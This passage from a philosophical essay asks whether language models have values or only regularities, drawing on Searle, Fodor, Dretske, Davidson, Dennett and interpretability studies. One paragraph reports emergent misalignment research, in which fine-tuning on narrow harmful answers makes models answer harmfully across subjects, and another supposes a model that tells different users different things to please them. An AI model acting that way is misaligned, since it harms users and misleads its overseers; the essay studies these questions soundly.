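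A defender of the cluster view can ask which mark is essential. Belief that a thing is valuable once looked like a good candidate, but Kubala's cases count against it. Besides the football fan, he describes someone devoted to a trashy television show. She watches it regularly, would be upset if the network canceled it, and finds that reaction fitting, although she can name nothing good about the show. She doesn't value it merely as a way to relax, since she might not care about other shows that are more relaxing. The only evidence that she secretly believes the show is good would be her emotions and behavior, so positing that belief would explain nothing more. Other supposedly essential marks may also face counterexamples. A paralyzed person who can no longer do anything for animals can still value their welfare, but this example is less damaging than it looks, because she would act if she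 could and so keeps the disposition to act.

A second defense is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. D then scores 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, while A scores 0.032, B scores 0.067 and C scores 0.001. D is now the least of a value, and C is still below A and B. The partial ordering never required ranking D above the others, since D scores lower than each of them on guiding action.

Multiplication makes every mark necessary, which is probably too strict, but a formula could make only one of them necessary. Dung's account of agency has roughly this structure, with goal-directedness as the minimum and the other dimensions added to it. The degree view can accept a necessary mark, because as a disposition's influence on action shrinks toward zero, the product gradually shrinks with it. Accepting one would contradict the cluster view, which claims that no mark is strictly necessary. If a necessary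 mark is either present or absent, with no degrees in between, the difference between values and mere regularities may be one of kind.

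## Is there a principled line between valuing and mere regularity?

A necessary condition for valuing that doesn't come in degrees would not by itself establish the cutoff view, since a condition can divide cases arbitrarily, as a pass mark divides exam scripts. A defender of the view also needs a reason to draw the line there, for instance that the condition explains something important about values.

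The best-known proposals for such a line come from philosophers who asked what separates things that have minds from things that don't. Their answers matter here because something that cannot want anything cannot value anything. But they may settle only part of the question. The woman with a stutter clearly has a mind, yet her stutter is not a value, so a test for minds gives a necessary condition for valuing without distinguishing a person's values from her tics.

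### The thirsty lawn

Philosophers call the property of being about something, or directed at something, intentionality. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle distinguished three cases using sentences about thirst, in a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). Someone who has drunk nothing all day and says "I am thirsty" describes a real desire to drink, which has intrinsic intentionality. The French for "I am very thirsty" has derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from how French speakers use it. Someone who says that an unwatered lawn is thirsty is speaking figuratively, and the lawn has only "as-if" intentionality, which Searle does not count as a kind of intentionality.

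Searle draws this line because without it everything would have a mind. Water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were looking for the easiest route. If such behavior were enough for having a goal, the water would have one, and so would almost anything else. Some researchers accepted part of this conclusion. In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle reports that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought a theory with this result must be wrong.

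Searle draws the line at consciousness. Even an unconscious desire has intrinsic intentionality only if the person could in principle become conscious of it. He also held that no program is sufficient by itself for thinking. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he concluded that only brains, and machines with equivalent causal powers, can think. On this view, a language model running on ordinary computer chips has no values. Its words have derived intentionality, because they mean what English speakers mean by them, and its apparent concern for animals is like the thirst we attribute to a lawn. More training would not give the model values, however consistent its choices became.

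The water example shows that behaving as if one had a goal is not always enough for valuing, but it does not show that the difference between valuing and mere regularity is sharp. Someone who thinks the difference is one of degree can agree that water wants nothing, because water has almost none of the marks of valuing. On that view, water and people only need to be far apart on a scale, as a single grain of wheat and a heap are.

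One can also accept that very simple systems have goals but deny that they have minds. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the temperature be 70 degrees, although it may have no desires in the ordinary sense. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or wanting that something is so, and he calls states like the thermostat's goal generalized propositional attitudes. On this approach, goals are much more common than minds, so having a goal is far from enough for having a value.

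Cappelen and Dever object that human thoughts often have derived intentionality too. In their example, Alex thinks that quarks come in three colors. Her thought has this content because the English sentence already had it, and she could not have had the thought before she learned the vocabulary. Even the content of what she sees depends on how evolution shaped her perceptual systems. If getting content from outside disqualified a language model from having beliefs and desires, it would disqualify Alex too.

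Searle answers that by "intrinsic" he just means real, as opposed to apparent or borrowed, and that a real thought can depend on things outside the thinker. But then he needs another way to tell which intentionality is real, and he offers consciousness. His line is therefore only as principled as the claim that wanting something requires at least the potential to be conscious of wanting it. If Lee is right that most theories of consciousness entail that it comes in degrees, the line may not be sharp.

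### Paramecia and crumpled shirts

Jerry Fodor located the difference in inner representations rather than in consciousness. On his representational theory of mind, desiring something means having a representation of it that plays a certain role. Suppose a woman has a representation of hens living outdoors. It plays the role of a desire if it combines with her beliefs about farms to make her buy one brand of eggs rather than another, and the role of a belief if it makes her expect to see hens when she walks past the farm.

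Fodor's critics asked which things have such representations. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, reacts to its surroundings, but if it has representations, there seems to be no good reason to deny them to paper clips. Fodor answered in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), and Silvers (1989) summarizes his argument in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*. Some properties, such as the brightness of a light, figure in laws of nature, while others, such as being a crumpled shirt, do not. If a creature reacts only to properties that figure in laws, a law connecting the property to the reaction explains its behavior, and representations would add nothing to the explanation. But no law describes how crumpled shirts affect the things around them, so a person who picks out the crumpled shirts in a pile must be working out which things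 are crumpled shirts, and that requires representing them.

The line is principled because it falls where laws alone can no longer explain a system's behavior. Silvers nevertheless thinks that there are counterexamples and that Fodor's arguments are inconclusive. The test may also be circular. A simple spam filter reacts to advertisements, and there are no laws of nature about advertisements, so the filter seems to pass. Fodor could reply that it reacts only to particular words and adds up a score for each. But this reply assumes that the filter doesn't represent advertisements, which the test was supposed to decide.

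Language models would probably pass this test. They react to cruelty to animals in many wordings and languages, and cruelty, like being a crumpled shirt, is not a property in the laws of physics. But passing shows only that a model has representations, and Fodor's account of desire also requires them to play the right role. Chalmers explains why this matters for safety. If researchers find that the concepts of killing and of humans are active in a model, the model could be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even a complete proposition could be something the model aims at, believes or merely supposes.

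Requiring that a representation play a role in guiding choices helps separate values from habits. A model can end every answer with a summary without internally representing a summary as something to bring about, and such a habit would lack a component that every desire has. The role might still come in degrees, because a representation could guide a model's choices in some tasks but not in others.

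### When meaning explains behavior

Fred Dretske worried that an inner state might have a meaning that makes no difference to anything. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words she is singing have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had none. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he tried to identify the cases in which meaning does make a difference.

Dretske's answer depends on learning. Suppose a bird has an inner state that occurs when a monarch butterfly is in front of it. After the bird eats a monarch and gets sick, the same state makes it turn away. The state came to control the bird's movements because it indicates monarchs, so its meaning helps explain why the bird turns away. The metal strip in a thermostat also indicates temperature, by bending, but an engineer connected it to the furnace. What the strip indicates therefore explains the furnace's behavior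 only through the engineer's purposes. Dretske thus draws the line between systems in which meaning affects behavior because of their own history and systems that get their purposes from a designer.

On this view, a language model is more like the bird than the thermostat. No engineer connects its inner states to its outputs by hand. Training strengthens the connections that improve its predictions or raise its scores, and these connections often help because the inner states carry useful information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training therefore meets the requirement of some theories that representations come from a selective process. Cappelen and Dever point out that a goal can belong to a child even if her parents instilled it. The same reasoning could answer a critic who objects that developers chose what to train the model for.

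However, Dretske's distinction based on meaning does not separate values from learned habits. A model may have an inner state that indicates its answer is complete, and training may have made this state trigger a summary because raters preferred answers that ended with one. The state's meaning would then explain the summary, just as the meaning of the bird's inner state explains why it avoids monarchs.

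Dretske's separate account of desire, which Schroeder's theory builds on, is more demanding because it ties desire to reward. Thirst, for example, makes water rewarding to a rat, and the rat then learns to repeat whatever led to the water. When a rater's score drives a model's training, the reward comes from outside the model, and nothing inside the model needs to make summaries or the welfare of animals rewarding to it. A model could therefore have many meaningful inner states without having any desires.

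### A web of attitudes

According to Donald Davidson, nobody can have just one desire. To want hens to live outdoors, a person must believe that hens are animals, that a cage confines what is in it, and much else. He also thought that only creatures that communicate with others can think. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, he drew these conclusions from what someone would need to interpret a stranger. Chalmers describes the task as starting from facts about the stranger's behavior and solving for beliefs, desires and meanings. The interpreter could not begin without assuming that the stranger is mostly consistent and rational. Physicists make no such assumption about electrons. Davidson could therefore say that his line separates things to which standards of rationality apply from things to which they don't.

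This seems to make thought all or nothing, although children acquire it gradually. Davidson recognized the difficulty. *Davidson's Challenge*, a page from a lecture course on the origins of mind, quotes a 1999 passage in which he considers a child who can use only a few words. He thought any attempt to describe what is going on in the child's head would fail. We have many vocabularies for describing nature without minds, and another for thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". The difference could still be one of kind, with a long transition that neither vocabulary fits. Chalmers's generalized attitudes and Schwitzgebel's starred beliefs are attempts to supply some of the missing vocabulary.

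Hutto and Satne (2018), in *Demystifying Davidson*, find two strands in Davidson's work. In one, he emphasizes what sets thought apart from the rest of nature, and in the other, he tries to find a place for thought within it. They argue that the strands conflict only when taken to extremes.

It is hard to say which side of Davidson's line a language model falls on. Unlike the child, it is fluent, and its writing seems to express a huge number of connected beliefs. But Davidson also thought that words get their meaning partly from objects that speakers respond to together, and models have learned mostly from text. A model's text may also be more coherent than whatever produces it.

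Davidson's web is more useful than Searle's or Fodor's test for telling values from mere regularities within a single mind. The stutter does not depend on what the woman believes, and she has no reasons for it. The habit of writing summaries is just as isolated. The commitment to animal welfare depends on beliefs about farms, and it changed what one woman bought when those beliefs changed. Yet these connections can be few or many, so even with a principled line between having thoughts and not having them, the difference between values and regularities within a mind may be graded. Endorsement on reflection, response to reasons or the right history could each serve as the line instead.

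### The inner states of language models

Goldstein and Levinstein do not choose one theory of representation. They collect conditions from several and argue that language models meet all of them:

- information: inner states carry information about the world;
- causal power: these states affect what the system does;
- reasoning: they combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning;
- structure: the relations between them mirror the relations between the things they represent;
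- selection: they came from a selective process similar to evolution.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that used the model's internal activity to predict whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7 percent. This shows that the model's inner states carried the information but not that the model used it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the inner states to represent a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. In another test, they left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model did just as well on those games as on the rest.

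The evidence about structure comes from language models trained on ordinary text. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the names and numerical color codes of some reddish colors, and it could then work out codes for shades of blue.

These results make it hard to deny that language models represent things, but they do not show that the models want anything. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it wanted to win. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask separately whether language models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal.

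Here they find the evidence inconclusive. A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's behavior, and they consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to beat the user at chess and has no interest in poetry, while the next wants to write a good poem. Or the model may have a single stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it.

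Neither reply does much to show that the model values animals, even though it ranks them highly. If every conversation creates a new agent, each agent's desires end with its conversation and are more like cravings than values. The agents might all share a concern for animals because they run on the same weights, but that concern would still have to persist across changes of wording. If the model's underlying goal is to please the user, that goal might be a value, but the ranking of animals would be only a means to it.

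Agents that write software provide stronger evidence of stable goals. They break a large task into parts, test their code and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: users set these agents' goals, each session may begin without any memory of earlier ones, and training may have given the agents a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The patchwork matters most for values. An employee also works toward goals that her employer sets, but her values show in what she refuses to do and how she treats people along the way. Similarly, researchers would have to look for an agent's values in what stays constant when its tasks change.

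### Bodies, histories and selves

Some philosophers and psychologists think that much more is missing than stability. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that language models have inner representations of emotions that affect what they do. Zare's question is what a model would need in order to have emotional character, meaning stable and integrated emotional dispositions of its own. The paper sets out three conditions:

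- regulatory embodiment: the system monitors and responds to conditions that affect whether it can keep operating, such as the charge of a battery;
- temporal continuity: past events change the system's expectations and commitments instead of merely being available in a log;
- an integrated self-model: the system has a lasting organization that keeps track of its own abilities, history and commitments, and its values are tied to that organization.

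These conditions exist because an emotion could occur in a system without belonging to it. A model can ignore a sentence that describes a low battery, and a later sentence can contradict it, but an empty battery stops a robot no matter what anyone writes. According to Zare, only stakes like this can make a bad state bad for the system. Similarly, a stored record of past kindness is not gratitude unless it changes how the system treats the person who was kind. Zare cites Kovač and colleagues' finding that the values models express become less stable as conversations get longer, which suggests that a model's persona doesn't maintain itself the way a person's character does.

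Current language models lack emotional character on this account. It is less clear that they lack values, because a being might value something without meeting all three conditions. The woman committed to animal welfare cares about hens for reasons other than her own survival. If an illness left her unable to form new memories, she would probably still care about them. Zare could reply that her concern formed while she had a body and a continuous history, but then whether she values the hens' welfare would depend on how her concern began rather than on her present condition.

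The conditions are also not clearly all or nothing. Zare allows that future agents could meet weak or partial versions of each. His requirements for a value in particular are close to the marks of valuing. A value should influence perception, planning and action in varied settings, persist when nobody is there to approve, and cohere with other commitments. It can do each of these to a greater or lesser extent.

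### The sorites argument from training

The sorites paradox seems to provide a quick way to show that no language model values anything:

1. A network with random starting weights values nothing.
2. If a network values nothing, one more small update to its weights does not make it value something.
3. Training is a series of small updates.
4. Therefore no trained network values anything.

Each update changes the network's parameters, or weights, so slightly that a user would not normally notice any difference in the answers. This makes the second premise very plausible.

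Something must be wrong with the argument, because a similar one would show that adults have no values. An embryo values nothing, and no single second of growth turns a being without values into one with them, yet adults have values. Like the argument about heaps, the original argument can also be run in reverse, to conclude that if a trained model values honesty, so does the random network it started as.

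Each theory of vagueness implies that this argument fails for the same reason as the argument about heaps. On the epistemic theory, for example, one particular training update created the first value, although nobody can find out which. All three theories are compatible with a trained network having values, but none of them determines whether it does. Each is also compatible with both the cutoff view and the degree view.

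A value could differ in kind from a mere regularity even though the weights change smoothly during training. Water, for example, cools gradually but changes state when it freezes. Whether training ever produces a comparable change is an empirical question, and there is some evidence that it does.

Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, the network first memorized the examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new sums too. The researchers found that it had learned a general method, which places the numbers around a circle and adds by moving along it. The network then lost the parts that had stored the memorized answers.

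Memorizing sums and calculating them differ in kind, yet the network went from one to the other through small updates. Its scores on new sums rose abruptly, but Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been growing gradually inside the network before the scores rose. An abrupt change in behavior is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change in its causes. For values, the example suggests checking whether a model has learned many sympathetic answers about dogs, cats and horses, or has something general that produces the right answer about an animal it has never read about.

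In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied a change closer to values. They trained models further on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice. The models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They produced this effect by training only a very small set of added parameters, which made the process easier to follow. They found what they call a phase transition, in which the direction these parameters pushed the model's internal activity changed sharply within a short stretch of training. This corresponded to a rapid change in behavior.

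This resembles freezing more than a jump in a single test score does, because the models' answers changed on many subjects together. But even a short stretch of training contains many updates, so the second premise of the sorites argument may still hold. The transition also does not show that the models acquired a value. They might have learned to write as a malicious character would, without wanting anything that such a character wants. The most relevant evidence for the cutoff view would be an abrupt change in a condition its defenders consider essential, such as an inner representation taking on the role of a desire, but the experiment did not test for that.

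### Arguments from a missing feature

Most arguments that language models have no values follow the same pattern. A critic names a feature, argues that models lack it and concludes that they have no desires. Cappelen and Dever call this the "Game of Lacks" and describe several ways to respond.

Sometimes the feature is unnecessary, because people or animals can have the mental state without it. Many philosophers connect desire with pleasure, for example, but Cappelen and Dever mention that Dever wants to run another 50-kilometer race and takes no pleasure in the thought of having done so. In other cases, a model may have the feature in an unfamiliar form. If the point of pleasure is to motivate action, a model might have some other state that motivates action.

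Cappelen and Dever's most controversial response is to turn the critic's argument around. Suppose there is strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If the objector's only evidence is that most people in the area don't own guns, we should conclude that Smith probably does. Similarly, if there is good evidence that a model has desires, and desires require pleasure, then there is some evidence that the model feels pleasure. Cappelen and Dever consider it almost certain that ChatGPT understands questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They then argue from the connections between mental states that it also has beliefs, plans and desires. They thus use Davidson's web to argue for attributing a mind to a model, because a system that has one part of the web must have the rest.

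The weakness of this strategy is that each further step needs its own support. Cappelen and Dever say they are far less confident in their philosophical arguments than in the observation they start from. Claims about values go well beyond that observation. Even if it is obvious that a model has answered a question about France, it is not obvious that the model values animals. And even if every mind must have some desires, it doesn't follow that the model's ranking of animals is one of them.

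Their challenge is still very useful for testing proposed cutoffs. Davidson's language requirement seems to exclude dogs and infants, who apparently want things. Requiring temporal continuity may exclude people with severe amnesia. Fodor's requirement is harder to attack in this way, because it is difficult to think of a creature that clearly has desires but no inner state that plays the role of a desire.

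Cappelen and Dever also warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind. Young children make things up and contradict themselves, and nobody doubts that they have minds. This is a good reply to someone who cites a model's mistakes as proof that it doesn't think, but a much weaker reply to doubts that the model holds a particular value. If a woman's choices about animals reversed whenever someone reworded the question, she would still have a mind, but we would have good reason to doubt that she values animals.

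### Reading desires off inner states

Even if Fodor was right about what a desire is, finding one inside a language model may be very difficult. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticize a common method of looking for mental states in models. Researchers list the features of a belief, a desire or an intention, find an inner state that seems to have them, and conclude that the model has that attitude. Friedman and Duede argue that the method is too fragile because the same inner state usually fits several descriptions.

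Much of the evidence concerns belief. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. One such probe worked on affirmative statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later work overcame many of these problems. But a probe that appears to detect truth might instead be detecting what most experts believe, since the two usually coincide. Current probes also can't easily distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. To tell whether she believes it, one has to see whether her attitude changes after the trial.

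The same difficulty affects the search for values. Suppose researchers find an inner state that is active whenever a model reads about suffering animals and that makes it choose to help them. The state might represent suffering as something to prevent, what a kind person would say next, or a topic on which raters reward sympathy. All three would produce the same choices in most tests. Researchers could tell them apart only by testing situations where they lead to different behavior, such as a task where helping animals would displease the user.

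An inner state can be misleading even when researchers can trace its effects, as an example about intention shows. In one study, a model writing a couplet had picked "hat" as the final rhyme, but "cat" continued to influence how it wrote the line. Williams took this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment to its plan that an intention requires. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a second option open while they carry out a plan. The observation is compatible with both interpretations, and choosing between them requires knowing how the model acts in other circumstances.

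Cappelen and Dever have a related doubt about how researchers label parts of a network. Researchers may conclude that a part detects snouts because the images that most strongly activate it look like a dog's snout. But the researchers supplied the label "snout", and something about the network has to make it the right label.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic because researchers have complete access to a language model's inner workings, which nobody has to a human brain. They expect it to become clearer over time whether models have the inner states that Fodor's theory requires. They also think those states would have to guide behavior stably across prompts, which is close to what Friedman and Duede demand. A defender of the cutoff view can accept all of this. Difficulty in finding a line does not show that the line isn't there, and behavior in many settings can be evidence of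 an inner state without being that state. But the defender then has to explain what the inner state adds if two models would behave alike in every possible situation and only one had it.

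## Does a model have a value whenever that best explains its behavior?

An interpretationist would answer that the inner state adds nothing. Interpretationism is the view that a system has a belief or desire if attributing it is part of the best explanation of the system's behavior. On this view, two models that would behave alike in every situation want the same things, whatever is inside them. Davidson held one version of the view, and Daniel Dennett developed another with machines in mind from the start.

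### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances:

- the physical stance: work out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of physics;
- the design stance: assume that the machine works as its designers intended, and predict its behavior from its program or function;
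- the intentional stance: treat the machine as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

Most people take the design stance toward an alarm clock. They can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, and they need the physical stance only if something goes wrong. Tracing every current through a chess computer would take far too long, and Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope is to look for the strongest move and expect the computer to play it. This seldom picks out a single move, but it reduces a long list of legal moves to a handful.

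At that time Dennett claimed only that attributing beliefs and desires to the computer helped to predict it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the much stronger claim that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view, having a belief or desire just is having behavior whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief or desire. If we extend the idea to values, a model values animal welfare when the best interpretation of its behavior includes a lasting concern for animals that helps to predict its choices in many situations.

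This view seems to imply that everything has beliefs. Dennett raised the problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. But Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit what everyone already knew the lectern would do. The attribution fails because it predicts nothing that we couldn't predict without it.

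Treating people as rational agents, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, captures patterns that physical predictions can miss, so it isn't only a substitute for better physics. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street by tracking particles, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also see him as an agent, they miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That fact does not depend on how clever the observer is. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well its predictions turn out is objective.

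### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to define what is objective here. His main example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, so the picture shows five black bars, with some random errors. Listing the color of every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Writing "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes fewer bits if there are few exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

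Suppose that describing the bars takes 50 bits and giving the position of each exception takes 10. A picture with 20 exceptions then needs 50 + 20 × 10 = 250 bits, and one with 60 needs 650. At 85 exceptions, the message reaches 900 bits, the length of the complete list, and describing the bars no longer saves anything. The saving shrinks steadily and reaches zero at an exact point, but that point depends on the code. With a more efficient way of recording exceptions, describing the bars would still save bits when a third of the dots were wrong.

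The website Geometry Matters reproduces a similar test by Tyler Millhouse on real image files. He compressed six 65-kilobyte images with increasing noise, and the resulting files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. The first image is almost all pattern and the last has none that the software could use, with no obvious break in between.

Predicting a rational agent from its goals can take far less computation than predicting it from its parts. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a simulated world in which each square of a grid turns on or off depending only on its own state and its eight neighbors. A large enough arrangement of squares could work as a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its moves by updating trillions of squares hundreds of thousands of times, or by working out the best move. The second method will sometimes give the wrong answer, but a person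 can do it in her head. Researchers have since built formal measures of goal-directedness on this idea.

### Moving the bar

Attributing a goal to a system is justified when it predicts what the system will do in situations where its usual behavior would fail. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett imagines a mouse trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. Everything the mouse has done so far fits two descriptions: it has a fixed routine of four steps and a push, or it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will provide it. If the experimenters then move the bar an inch farther away, a mouse with only the routine will stop after four steps and jab its nose into the air. A mouse that wants food will take a fifth step, which is what Dennett expects.

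Researchers could use the same kind of test to separate values from mere regularities in language models. Suppose a user tells the model with the habit of ending every answer in a summary that her screen cuts off everything after 200 words. If the model values giving her a summary, it will put the summary first or shorten the rest, but if it has only the habit, it will write as usual and she won't see the summary. An equivalent test for the model that ranks animals highly would be a task in which expressing sympathy doesn't help them, such as choosing an egg supplier from a spreadsheet that lists how many hens share each cage but never mentions welfare.

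Predictions like these depend on beliefs as well as goals. Dennett also considers a man whom experimenters have trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If they show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, he will press the button under the line that looks longer. Similarly, we would expect a model that values animals to choose the wrong supplier if the figures in the spreadsheet are false, and to change its choice when someone corrects them.

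A defender of the routine can always make it more complicated. Perhaps the mouse walks until its nose touches something and then pushes. But if the experimenters put a barrier in its path, or replace the bar with a string, the routine needs another amendment. Each amendment makes the description longer, while "it wants food" stays just as short. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a related point with its "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues. The goal unites these cases, and no account of the animal's chemistry picks out just them. A thermostat seems to fail this condition because one simple mechanism covers everything it does.

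The habit of writing summaries probably fails the unity condition too, since a single inner state could trigger every summary. A concern for animals that showed in menus, purchases and plans for medical research would have no such simple trigger. The condition can therefore separate a value from a habit within one system, which Searle's and Fodor's tests did not do well. But if researchers found one inner state behind all the model's efforts to protect animals, that state would unite these efforts just as well as the goal does. A strict reading of the condition would then imply that the model doesn't value animals, although Fodor would have taken the same discovery as evidence that it does.

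### A steady gain or a contest

Dennett thought the difference was graded. In *True Believers*, he imagines improving a thermostat. At first it has at most half a dozen beliefs, and they are hardly about temperature, because the same device, connected differently, could regulate the speed of a train or the water in a tank. Then its owner adds a camera that recognizes shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device suits fewer other jobs, and its inner states become more definitely about heat. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world. He concludes that people and thermostats differ in degree, though by a very large degree.

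In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett used the word "sorta" for intermediate cases. A simple robot sorta believes that there is a wall ahead and sorta wants to avoid it. Similarly, the ancestors of mammals included many creatures that were sorta mammals, and no single birth produced the first real mammal. "Sorta" resembles Schwitzgebel's "kind of", but Dennett's standard is how well an attribution predicts behavior, rather than how well the system matches a stereotype.

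However, interpretationists can easily add a line between systems that have beliefs and desires and systems that don't. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosopher William Child. On pure interpretationism, a system that we can interpret as having certain beliefs and desires thereby has them. On supplemented interpretationism, it has them only if some further condition also holds. Some pure versions seem to imply that even thermometers have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read Dennett as avoiding this by requiring that attributing beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

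As an explanation of a model's behavior, a value can improve gradually relative to a set of habits, yet become the better explanation at a definite point. Suppose that it takes 100 bits to describe a model as valuing animals, and 20 bits to describe a separate habit for each kind of task in which it protects them. If both descriptions predict its behavior equally well, the shorter one is the better explanation. With three kinds of task, the habits are better because they take only 60 bits. With five, the two descriptions tie, and with six, the value is better because the habits take 120 bits. This threshold is less arbitrary than the pass mark on an exam, because nobody chose it.

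The line is still exact, but it doesn't mark a difference in kind. Not much changes between the fifth kind of task and the sixth, and a model just past the line has far more in common with a model just short of it than with a committed person. The line also moves if we measure descriptions differently, as it did with the dots, or if we care more about accuracy and less about simplicity. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) leaves room for borderline cases in each part of its proposal that a hypothesis explains behavior well if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and makes sufficiently accurate predictions in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances.

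Whether a model has a value whenever that best explains its behavior also depends on what "best" means. If the best explanation is the one that predicts most accurately, the physical stance would always provide it in principle, and neither people nor models would want anything. If it is the most accurate one that anyone can currently use, a model could lose its values when researchers learned to predict it from its inner workings. Dennett rejects this, since he thinks it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. The best explanation must therefore be the one that captures the pattern most efficiently, regardless of who can use it.

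### Two interpretations of one model

Sometimes two interpretations predict a person's behavior equally well. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who have different theories about what a woman named Ella believes and wants. The theories agree on most points. Where they disagree, sometimes Brown predicts correctly and sometimes Jones does, and each attributes his own failures to noise. They may even disagree about whether Ella will decide to kill herself. Dennett thinks that both patterns could be real, and that there need not be a deeper fact that settles which beliefs and desires are really hers. Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Dennett considers the comparison misleading because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

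The same could happen with a language model. One interpreter might hold that it values animals but sometimes gives in to users who don't. Another might hold that it values the approval of users, most of whom like kindness to animals. If both predict its behavior equally well, on Dennett's view there may be no fact about which of these values the model has. A mathematical result that behavior alone does not determine an agent's preferences lends this some support. In *True Believers*, Dennett called the problem practically negligible for human beings, because their behavior is so complex that two very different interpretations will rarely fit it equally well. The problem is much more serious for a model that researchers have tested only with multiple-choice questions.

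Language can also make a value look more definite than it is. In Dennett's example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. If the customer names a number, he ends up with a more precise desire than he had before. A researcher does something somewhat similar by asking a model to choose between saving ten dogs and giving a stranger some money. The model has to name one outcome, so its answers will look decisive whether or not it has a definite preference.

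In *Real Patterns*, Dennett shows how a gradual process can produce sharp edges. He made a picture in which black dots were densest around five positions and gradually thinned out between them. He then repeatedly picked a strip of three dots at random and gave all three the majority color. Bars with fairly clean edges appeared, although no step in the process drew a bar. Fodor expected the pattern we see in a person's behavior to appear again, more clearly, as a pattern of representations in the brain. Dennett thought Fodor might be right, but he thought the pattern in behavior would be real either way.

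### Interpreting chatbots and agents

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, was an early and skeptical application of these ideas to modern language models. Shanahan accepted the intentional stance as a convenient shorthand but warned against taking it literally. He argued that someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, but a model can give it without knowing anything about the Moon. Shanahan thought that belief in the full sense requires an ability to check claims against the world. He allowed that larger systems built around a model might have this ability, and agents that run programs and read the results now have some of it.

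Lederman and Mahowald begin with a similar view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written but means nothing by it. Bibliotechnism is compatible with models writing new sentences. A crude program that replaced one name with another could turn a sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is new and meaningful, but its meaning still comes from human writers.

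Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, though probably nobody had used it for him before. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight.

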